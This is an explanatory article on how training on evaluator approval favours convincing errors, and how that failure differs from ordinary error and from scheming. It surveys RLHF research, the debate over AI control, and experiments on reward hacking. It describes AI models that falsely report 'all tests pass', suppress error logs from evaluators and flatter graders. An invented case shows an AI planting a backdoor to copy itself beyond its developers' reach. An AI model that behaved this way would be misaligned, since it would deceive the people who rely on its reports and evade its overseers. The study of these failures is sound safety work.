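# AI output optimized to look good to evaluators: between ordinary error and scheming

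## Ordinary error, scheming and the case between them

Approval-optimized output is work by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has certain features because evaluators approved of them during training, whether or not those features make the work better. An evaluator can be a person, another AI, a model that predicts people's ratings, or a set of automatic tests. Much approval-optimized output is good, since evaluators often approve of good work. But when evaluators cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, training can favour convincing mistakes, even in a system with no hidden aim.

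People who work on AI safety often sort failures into ordinary errors and deliberate deception, in which a system misleads its overseers for reasons of its own. Convincing mistakes that training has favoured fit neither category well. They might be as common as ordinary errors and as hard to detect as deliberate deception. Whether they are affects where developers should focus their effort, because a safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing to prevent another.

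### How approval trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing, until it can continue a passage plausibly. Then they shape it into an assistant. In May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates the models behind ChatGPT, and its process follows the usual order. It takes the text predictor, trains it further on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

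When the scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use a set of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would pick. The common version, described in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer gets a number, and the more one answer's number exceeds another's, the more likely a person is to prefer it. The reward model then scores new answers, and training makes the first model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well and less likely to write others.

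In this loop, the quality of an output affects training only through the evaluators' verdicts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early experiment in which a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. On another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. The robot need not have had any notion of a person to fool. Movements that looked like grasping from one camera angle won approval, and training made them more frequent. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the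 measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

Evaluators now include the public, since ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that one update relied too heavily on short-term feedback, which made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. In programming, where a computer can run the code and check the result, automatic tests now do much of the evaluation, but they also have gaps.

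How much an evaluator can be trusted depends on the task. A useful measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as right. This rate is low for a sum if the evaluator checks it with a calculator, but it may be high for a research plan, a legal strategy or a summary of two hundred documents. A hard-to-check task is one where the available evaluators cannot reliably tell success from the appearance of success.

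### Error and scheming

An ordinary error is a mistake whose form does not depend on what an evaluator can notice. For example, the model gets a date wrong, drops a minus sign or confuses two people with the same surname. Some of these mistakes are obvious and others are subtle.

Scheming is covertly working against one's overseers for a goal of one's own. It includes behaving well now to gain power later, and Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the standard account of this case. A model that understands how training works, and cares about something beyond its current task, may perform well because it expects a good score to leave it with more influence afterwards. Carlsmith's subjective estimate of the chance of this is about 25 per cent. The estimate is for a kind of AI that did not exist when he wrote, a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands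 its own situation and has gone through ordinary 2023-style training on long, varied, real-world tasks.

"Scheming" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* separates AIs that reason in this way during training from AIs that eventually take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. An AI could do either without the other, and either counts as scheming here.

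Scheming worries researchers partly because success in removing it looks the same as failure. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) points out that when training makes the bad behaviour disappear, the model may have stopped scheming or may have learned to conceal it better. Most software faults, such as rounding errors, don't create this uncertainty because the program doesn't learn to conceal them.

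### The argument over slop

John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) states the two-way contrast most sharply. Control research, which the safety organisation Redwood Research has championed, is the search for safety measures that work even if an AI deliberately tries to subvert them. Wentworth, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), thinks this research addresses a small part of the danger.

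Wentworth's argument uses a simplified model with two stages. The first is AI of roughly human ability, which can speed up research. The second is superintelligence, which is far beyond human ability and, he believes, very likely fatal unless someone has already solved its alignment. The hope behind control is that the human-level AI will help find that solution. Wentworth accepts that successful scheming by early systems might have a probability between 2 and 20 per cent, but he doesn't think it causes most of the disasters. On what he calls the median path, a laboratory asks its AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and the AI produces slop, meaning low-quality work that looks fine at first glance. Nobody can test the solution properly without building a superintelligence. The researchers believe the problem is solved, the laboratory goes ahead, and by the time anyone notices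 the mistake it is too late. This could happen even if the laboratory had correctly established that its AI was not scheming.

In a comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called it a reasonable account of control's limitations but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20 per cent of safety research. He thought it robustly good to stop an early scheming AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and he wanted a "substantial share" of effort to go to this work. He conceded that he had never justified a number for its importance in detail, because that would require forecasting a great deal about how powerful AI will develop.

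Another commenter put invented figures into Wentworth's model, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in the first stage and 99 per cent in the second. That gives humanity a 0.9 per cent chance of getting through both. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the chance rises to 0.95 per cent. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the second risk to 98 per cent, it rises to 1.8 per cent. The commenter concluded that both are worth funding. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks control is worthless, but with these figures the alignment money is eighteen times as effective, which is close to Wentworth's point about priorities. The commenter also assumed that a billion dollars buys equal progress in either field, measured in the odds of surviving each stage, and nobody knows whether it does.

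Eight months later, Wentworth returned to the exchange and correctly noted that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or fairly easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Both of them, though, were working with a division that Wentworth's own examples don't fit neatly. "Slop" describes how work looks, whatever its cause, and his post lists several variants of the bad path. In one, the AI is sycophantic and comes up with clever arguments that the research team's favourite ideas will work. In another, a researcher has the AI criticise its own proposal, and the criticism sounds good but contains subtle and lethal loopholes. Wentworth explains the loopholes by saying that arguments that sound good to these particular researchers are much easier to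 find than a real solution. These cases are not just blunders, since the content of the work depends on who will read it, but they are not schemes either, since the AI gets nothing out of it.

Shlegeris suggested studying how to get useful research out of scheming AIs separately from how to get it out of AIs that are not scheming, because the right techniques differ somewhat. That's sensible if people can tell which kind they are using, but one would expect convincing but wrong research from either kind.

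Ajeya Cotra (2021) had already described an intermediate type in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. She compared AI developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help, and some are Schemers, who have their own agendas. Between them are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child has no good way to tell the three apart. Cotra's Sycophant is a system that single-mindedly pursues approval, but output can be optimized for approval without coming from such a system. The robot hand in front of the camera is an example, since it is a stretch to say that the robot was pursuing anyone's approval.

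### One report, three histories

An invented example helps distinguish the cases. An online shop asks a coding AI to repair the program that calculates refunds. The AI sends back new code and a short report ending with the line "all tests pass". The code is wrong and will refund too much money to customers who bought at a discount. The manager reads the report and approves the change.

Suppose this was an ordinary error. The shop keeps two folders of tests, and the AI mistakenly ran the one for an older version of the refund program. Those tests all passed, and the AI reported that. The same mistake could have produced false alarms instead, because nothing about it favored results the manager would like.

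Now suppose it was approval-optimized output. During training, the AI wrote many reports on coding jobs, and the evaluators usually read them without rerunning the tests. Reports that ended "all tests pass" scored well, while those that ended "two tests fail and the cause is unclear" scored badly, even when they were accurate. After enough of this training, the model routinely ends its coding jobs with "all tests pass" and leaves out tests that might contradict that line, without having any goal concerning what happens to the shop.

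If the AI was scheming, it wanted the flawed code in use because the flaw also opened a way into the shop's servers. It planned to use that access later to copy itself somewhere its developers could not reach. It ran the right tests, saw them fail, and wrote the line so that the manager would not check. If it had expected the manager to rerun the tests, it would have handed in clean code and waited for another chance.

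The manager sees the same sentence and the same bug in every version, but depending on the version, the remedy would be to point the AI to the right folder, change how evaluators grade reports, or treat the AI as an adversary. Real cases don't come with an account of how the behavior arose. When OpenAI wrote about scheming in 2025, it described pretending to have finished a task as a simple form of deception and an example of the most common failures in models then in use. That behavior could equally well have arisen the way the shop's report did in the approval-optimized version.

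Four questions separate the cases more usefully than the label "deception" does.

| Question | Ordinary error | Approval-optimized output that is wrong | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw fitted to what the evaluator misses? | Only by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a goal beyond the output? | No | None needed | Yes |
| Does behaviour depend on being watched? | No | Open | Yes |
| Does the system represent the flaw? | No | Open | Yes |

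Evidence from training experiments, from agents at work and from the insides of models bears on the two open cells. Definitions cannot fill them.

In the table, "fit" means that the evaluator's blind spot helped produce the flaw. The fact that the evaluator missed a flaw isn't enough to show this, because any mistake that survives a review is one the reviewer missed. If an editor catches nine out of ten misprints, every misprint left in the published book is one the editor missed, but we can't infer anything about the typist from that. To show fit, a researcher has to look at what training rewarded, or compare models before and after training. A single bad output will rarely be enough.

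"None needed" in the row about goals covers several possibilities. A model might have only a bundle of habits that happened to score well. It might have a fairly general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims, which Ryan Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). It might be training-gaming, or working out how training scores behaviour and acting to score well. Alex Mallen's broader term, fitness-seeking, covers motivations aimed at whatever made a model do well in training, including the pursuit of reward. A schemer may also game its training, but as a means to another goal.

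A schemer behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, because good behaviour otherwise gets in the way of its goals. OpenAI reports that it and its partner Apollo Research found a similar pattern when they edited models' written reasoning. The models withheld or distorted information more often when the thought "this may be a test" was removed, and less often when it was added. Training on approval could plausibly give a model the simple habit of writing "all tests pass", which it should then do whether or not anyone is looking. It could also plausibly teach a model something more like "write it when nobody will rerun the tests", and that model would change its behaviour under observation, much as a schemer does.

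A model represents the flaw, in the sense of the last row, if it carries information somewhere in its internal workings that the work is bad, whether or not it ever puts this into words. Wentworth and one of his readers disagreed about whether a capable model must do this. The reader argued that an AI as good at alignment research as he was would have to be aware that it was producing slop, as he would be if someone paid him by the word. Wentworth answered that a language model imitating mediocre researchers has no particular reason to think about what better ones would write, even if a different prompt would get better work out of it. He is right that awareness doesn't follow from ability, but his example is a model that imitates, and training on approval gives a model a reason to learn where its evaluators fail to look. Greenblatt found that the AIs he used would typically admit at once,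 when asked, that they had not completed the full instructions, which suggests that they had this information at some level while they were writing that they had finished.

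## How training on approval selects convincing errors

### Three rewards

The quality of an output, a person's rating of it and the score it earns in training can all differ. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats them as three separate rewards. R* is true quality, such as whether a program is correct. Measuring it usually takes experts, often several, with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. R-human is the rating a person gives in the time available. R-train is the number the training algorithm receives, usually from a reward model. In the refund example, R* depends on whether every customer gets the right amount back, R-human is the rating from someone who read the report, and R-train is a reward model's prediction of that rating.

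R-human differs from R* because evaluators have limited time and some work is too hard for them to judge. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. R-train differs from R-human because a reward model learns from a limited number of human choices and must estimate the rest.

Instead of training a reward model, developers sometimes write a rule that imitates the evaluator. Wen and colleagues did this for a set of programming problems that had an average of 34 tests each. Evaluators in their pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers had R-train reward any program that passed the two simplest tests. R-train imitated the evaluators well. Their verdicts correlated more closely with R-train (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and almost as closely as two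 evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

If a model exploits a flaw that exists only in R-train, people tend to notice the result. One early summarising system learned to score well on word overlap with reference summaries, but its own summaries were barely readable. But a reward model that learns from people's choices may also inherit their blind spots. If confident rhetoric misleads people, the reward model will probably score it highly, so the model being trained can learn rhetoric that works on people even though it never receives R-human during training. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where human approval rose much more than correctness did.

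### What training does to the odds

A model that chases reward without restraint may end up writing gibberish that happens to score well. Developers often guard against this with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the standard result for the best that a model can do under such a penalty:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

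The number β sets the weight of the penalty, exp is the exponential function, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights everything the starting model might have written so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. If one answer scores a point higher than another and β is 1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. With a lighter penalty, where β is 0.5, it multiplies them by about 7.4.

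The paper's title refers to Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. The starting model serves as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. When a model is trained on approval, the reward is evidence that an evaluator would like the output, and it is evidence of quality only as far as the evaluator can judge quality. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

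Because the formula multiplies each output's old probability, an output that the starting model would never write still has a probability of zero after training, whatever its reward. Two outputs with the same reward keep their old ratio of probabilities. If the starting model wrote convincing errors six times as often as correct answers, and the evaluator rates both equally, the trained model will still write them six times as often.

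The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training usually stops short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a certain distance. It reports a finding that, for the same amount of drift, training with the penalty yields more of the reward being trained on but no more of the true reward. So the formula is a guide to the direction of change but not to exact figures.

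### A worked example

The simplest form of training on approval is to collect a model's outputs, throw away the ones that the evaluator rejects, and train the model to imitate the rest. If it imitates them perfectly, each kind of output ends up with its share of the approved pile. (This is a special case of the formula, in which β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate.)

In an invented example, 5 per cent of a model's outputs on a hard task are correct, 65 per cent are visibly wrong and 30 per cent are convincingly wrong. The evaluator approves 90 per cent of the correct outputs, 10 per cent of the visibly wrong ones and 80 per cent of the convincingly wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it therefore approves 350, of which 45 are correct, 65 are visibly wrong and 240 are convincingly wrong. The new model's outputs have the same proportions as this approved set, so about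 13 per cent are correct, 19 per cent are visibly wrong and 69 per cent are convincingly wrong.

| | Correct | Visibly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approval rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 65% | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| After 1 round | 13% | 19% | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| After 2 rounds | 17% | 3% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| After 10 rounds | 35% | 0% | 65% | 84% | 80% |

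After one round, approval has nearly doubled and the false positive rate has more than doubled, although the evaluator would still give any particular output the same verdict as before. The false positive rate rose because training removed the kind of wrong output that the evaluator catches, which had been most of them, and left the kind that it approves.

The model's outputs are also now correct 13 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent, so a developer who compared the two models would rightly say that training had helped. But a user who relied on the evaluator's approval would be slightly worse off. The share of approved outputs that are correct rises from 13 per cent (45 of 350) before training to 17 per cent after one round, but the user now accepts far more outputs. Out of every 1,000 outputs, the user accepts 567 wrong ones, up from 305.

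Approval is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Between the second round and the tenth, correctness doubles, but approval rises by only about four points. A developer who watched only approval would see it level off after two rounds and might well stop there, when more than four fifths of the work was still wrong.

### The turning point

Correct work becomes more common relative to convincing errors in this example because the evaluator approves it slightly more often. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct work to convincing errors by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Convincing errors start out six times as common, so correct work takes 16 rounds to outnumber them.

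If the evaluator approved correct work and convincing errors at the same rate of 0.8, the ratio between them would never change. Visible errors would disappear, and correct work would settle at one output in seven. If the evaluator approved convincing errors more often than correct work, correct work would eventually disappear too. This could easily happen, because a correct answer may have to include unresolved problems that make it look less tidy and confident than a wrong answer written to suit the evaluator.

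Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out this turning point for GRPO, a common training algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group's. In their analysis, the result depends on Youden's index, which is the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Training drives out wrong answers if the index is above zero, has no systematic effect if it's zero, and makes wrong answers take over if it's below zero. They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while corrupting the rewards by known amounts, and accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the theory predicted. They conclude that while the index is positive, errors in the reward mostly affect how fast the model learns, not how accurate it eventually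 becomes.

This is reassuring only if the index doesn't change. Suppose that in the worked example the evaluator approves 80 per cent of correct outputs and 90 per cent of convincing errors. At the start, its false positive rate is only 35 per cent, because most errors are still visible, so the index is 0.45. An audit before training would pass this evaluator. After one round, the index has dropped to about 0.06, and after two it is negative. The share of correct outputs rises from 5 per cent to about 11 per cent, then falls below 5 per cent by the tenth round. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that both rates may shift as the model and the evaluator change, and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment. The example shows that the false positive rate can shift a lot just because training changes which errors the evaluator sees.

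### Why the cheaper strategy tends to win

In a notice recommending Greenblatt's post on apparent-success-seeking, LessWrong moderator Ronny Fernandez summarised an older and more general argument for expecting convincing errors. Training can choose between two strategies only to the extent that the evaluator can tell their outputs apart, so on hard-to-check tasks, being successful and looking successful earn the same reward. Looking successful is in some sense easier, so training ends up with models that try to look successful. These models will do well on easy-to-check tasks, where the only way to look successful is to be successful, but much worse on hard-to-check tasks.

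The argument depends on Fernandez's claim that the appearance of success is easier to produce than success itself. When two strategies earn equal rewards, the formula preserves their initial ratio, so an evaluator who can't tell them apart gives neither an advantage. Something else has to favour the appearance of success. One possibility is that a starting model is more likely to produce a plausible wrong answer than a right one, since most hard problems have many more of the former. Another is that, if training limits how long the model may work, it will more often finish something that looks complete than something that is complete. It may also be easier to learn to improve an answer's wording than its substance. Fernandez doesn't say which of these he has in mind, and they need not all hold for a given task.

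The argument fails when correct work is easy to produce. If the same gullible evaluator judged a model whose outputs were 60 per cent correct, 30 per cent visibly wrong and 10 per cent convincingly wrong, one round of training would raise correct work to 83 per cent and convincing errors to only 12 per cent. The argument also fails when the evaluator catches most convincing errors. If the evaluator in the original example approved only 20 per cent of them, 69 per cent of the model's work would be correct after two rounds, instead of 17 per cent. Some work, such as forecasts, becomes easier to check with time, and developers who are willing to wait can train on the later evaluation.

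The step from easy tasks to hard ones is less secure than the rest of the argument. A model that has had to do real work on thousands of checkable tasks might also do it on tasks that nobody checks. The rewards don't rule this out, because an honest model and one that optimizes only for looking successful score the same on the checkable tasks. How a model behaves outside its training tasks has to be tested empirically.

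*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which convincing errors did not become dominant. Zhang trained small coding models on short programming exercises with about three tests each. For some exercises, these tests always passed certain wrong programs. Other copies of the models trained on the same exercises with about a hundred tests each. After 400 training steps, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new exercises under the stricter tests. In that model, nearly half of the programs that passed the weaker tests but would have failed the stricter ones had real bugs. However, these wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

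This is roughly what the formula implies when right and wrong programs both pass every time, since neither should become more common relative to the other. It counts against the idea that any gap in the tests will eventually fill the model's work with bugs. But the models were small and the exercises short, and Zhang claims nothing about larger models or longer training. The models also had a fair chance of writing correct solutions to these exercises, and the argument about ease was not meant to cover such tasks.

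### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far, the evaluator has seen the whole output. But people who work with AI agents often see only a log or a closing report, and not most of the work itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) isolates this problem by assuming an evaluator who would judge correctly if they saw everything but who sees only part of it.

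In their model, everything that happens during a task has a true value. The evaluator looks at the part that is visible, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the attempt by its expected value under that belief. This rating is the attempt's apparent value. If the apparent value is higher than the true value, the difference is the overestimation error, and if it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. So for every attempt,

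apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

and the same equation holds for the averages over everything a model does.

With enough data, ordinary RLHF produces the model with the highest average apparent value. If this model has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the model with the highest average true value, then according to the equation, its overestimation error must be larger, its underestimation error must be smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases in which the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

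Lang and colleagues say a model shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher than a reference model's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true value are both lower. Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but the effort spent informing them makes the model's actual performance worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting describing last week's work in detail, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone on what to do next.

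The paper's main example of deceptive inflation is an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA, which lets programs run on the graphics chip. The evaluator reads a log, and the agent can add an instruction to its commands that discards error messages before they reach it. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the instruction. If it fails, the instruction removes the error message, leaving a log that doesn't mention CUDA. The evaluator then has to decide whether the agent never tried to install CUDA or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, the silent log gets a better rating than an honest error message. Training then favours the instruction, because it improves the rating when the installation fails and doesn't affect it otherwise.

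Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the evaluator is suspicious enough. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious that is, and in their simulations the agent switched to honest logging exactly where they had predicted. They also note that apparent and true value would agree on average if the evaluator knew precisely how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly. But the model changes during training, so an evaluator who had a fair idea of how often the untrained model hid its errors will be too trusting a few rounds later.

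Lang and colleagues tried telling the training algorithm what the evaluator can and can't see, and this produced the best behaviour in three of four small test cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the evaluator's choices didn't contain the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator with or without the hidden instruction, so more comparisons can't show how much the evaluator would mind it.

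Lang connects the theory to error rates in a blog post about *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If outputs are either right or wrong and the evaluator is always sure which, then an overestimation error is a false positive. So if RLHF changes a model's behaviour without making it right more often, one should expect the evaluator's false positive rate to rise, the rate at which they reject correct answers to fall, or both. The post mentions that evaluators can also make mistakes because they lack time or expertise, but leaves those causes to other researchers.

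### When the evaluator is an AI or a checklist

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers now commonly use another AI as the evaluator, and often give it a list of criteria for the particular question, called a rubric. This makes it practical to evaluate every output, but it also means that the same evaluator, with the same weaknesses, judges all of them.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an AI grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise is random and mostly cancels out over many outputs, but bias pushes scores the same way every time, so training can build on it. Earlier work has found that AI graders favour long answers, flattery and answers containing assurances that they are correct.

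Wang and colleagues planted such a bias in an AI grader to see how a model finds it. They added a fixed bonus to the grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tracked the bonus separately from the original score, so they could tell when a model had begun to collect bonuses instead of improving. This happened in six of their eight set-ups. On health questions, a model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. A model trained without the bonus reached 47.4.

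Models exploited a bias sooner when the feature it favoured already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, and the model began to exploit them around step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and the model did not begin to exploit it until about step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature which accompanies good work is reinforced along with it, until the feature is common enough to earn reward on its own. This evidence is tentative because it comes from only six runs. If the pattern holds more widely, models will first exploit the biases that look most like signs of quality.

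This can happen without anyone planting a bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with ordinary AI graders and rubrics, then had three stronger AIs recheck the results. Their weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly old OpenAI model. At intervals during training, they measured how much of the credit the model had newly gained was rejected by all three stronger AIs. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak grader. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, with no upward trend.

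The weak grader's mistakes were mundane. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. These three mistakes were about equally common, and their proportions hardly changed during training. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake in much the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often. So the models apparently produced more and more of what the graders were already getting wrong, rather than finding new ways to fool them.

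A stronger grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics had gaps. When the stronger AIs judged the model trained under that grader using the medical rubrics, they preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 86 per cent of questions. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much more long-winded. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 per cent was for being accurate or leaving out what an answer should. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

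This evidence is limited because the three rechecking AIs could share blind spots with the graders, and because the link between the rubrics' make-up and the worse answers is a correlation. But the disagreement between judgments made with and without a rubric is hard to attribute to a careless grader, because the same three AIs made both.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows how to predict which of an evaluator's weaknesses a model will exploit first. The AI graders in the study sometimes accepted absurd answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of absurd answer, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the grader accepted it. The product is the reward that kind of answer can be expected to collect, and the same calculation gave the 240 approved convincing errors in the worked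 example. The kind with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the kind that the grader accepted most often came first in only 6.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach their model the absurd answers beforehand, because it almost never produced them otherwise. Without that preparation, the model showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. This fits the formula, in which training can only multiply what is already there. It also suggests that crude loopholes may be less worrying than plausible mistakes, which models make all the time without being taught.

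Exploitation in these experiments occurred only on hard problems. The researchers used GRPO, which gives an accepted answer more weight when the other answers in its group fail. By their formula, the only accepted answer in a group of eight is reinforced about four and a half times as strongly as one of six accepted answers. On a hard problem, an accepted trick is often the only answer in its group to earn any reward, so the algorithm reinforces it more than it would on an easy problem, where several correct answers are also accepted.

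In several runs, another kind of absurd answer later overtook the first loophole, and in each case the grader accepted the new kind more often. The worked example has the same two phases. Early in training, outputs that are already common have the advantage. Later, small differences in approval rate start to matter, but only for outputs that the model still produces.

Developers have begun to design rubric-based rewards that are harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes omitting a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same list for long, and *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. Both methods work on an existing rubric, so neither can supply a criterion that nobody has thought of.

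### Selection without a goal

A model can go through this selection without any idea of an audience, like the robot hand in front of the camera. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, and their equations are the ones biologists use for competing types in a population. Moths came to look like bark without any plan to fool birds, because birds ate the ones that were easier to see.

The same effect appears without training when a model writes many answers to each question and only the one the evaluator likes best is returned. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Zhou in which this procedure inflated an AI grader's scores just as training had, on both programming and competition mathematics. The procedure doesn't change the model, so the model can't have acquired a wish to please the grader from the process.

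Lang and colleagues still call the result deception, which they define as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Lang says explicitly that the AI need not wish to cause the false belief. He thinks the word is justified because the end result for the person is the same. That is reasonable for judging how much harm a convincing error does, but less helpful for deciding whether the model would also lie about other things.

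Selection doesn't require the model to have a goal, but that isn't evidence that a trained model lacks one. Training can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same output. The refund report would have earned the same reward whether the model wrote it out of habit or as part of a scheme.

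## Controlled experiments on approval training

In theory, training on approval favours errors that evaluators can't tell from good work. Testing this with human evaluators is awkward because researchers need tasks on which they know the right answer and the evaluators don't.

Early experiments concentrated on sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that models tend to confirm what users believe, and that people sometimes approve flawed answers that agree with them. They also found some evidence that RLHF contributes to the habit. It is still unclear how much, since a model may have picked it up from human writing before RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether models could mislead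 people, but they explicitly told the models to deceive, so the test couldn't show whether a model would learn to mislead people from ordinary training.

### The same questions before and after training

Wen and colleagues had people judge the work of two small models, with about seven billion parameters each, before and after RLHF. The study used about 150 hours of human evaluation.

One model, Llama-2-7B, answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages several thousand words long. The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, wrote Python programs for APPS, a set of competition-style problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem.

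For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF twice, with different reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests.

The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question, which is enough time to read perhaps a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed. The programming evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers started with 45 reading evaluators and 20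 programming evaluators, and after a training phase they dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be pasting in answers from ChatGPT. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
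| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5 per cent of the outputs, which is worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On those questions, people accepted the trained model's wrong answers much more often than the untrained model's. Because the questions were the same, the difference can't be due to the trained model failing on questions that were harder to judge.

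The evaluators put similar effort into checking both versions of the model. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions with both, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71 and 76 per cent of evaluators in the two reading experiments and 90 per cent in the programming one, so the result did not come from a few easily misled people. The programming result is statistically weaker, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

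As a control, the researchers also trained models by rewarding correct answers, and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did with approval training. So the problem came from the approval reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. On the reading task, these models' arguments were often so unconvincing that evaluators said they were unsure, because the training hadn't rewarded good explanations.

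### What the models learned to do

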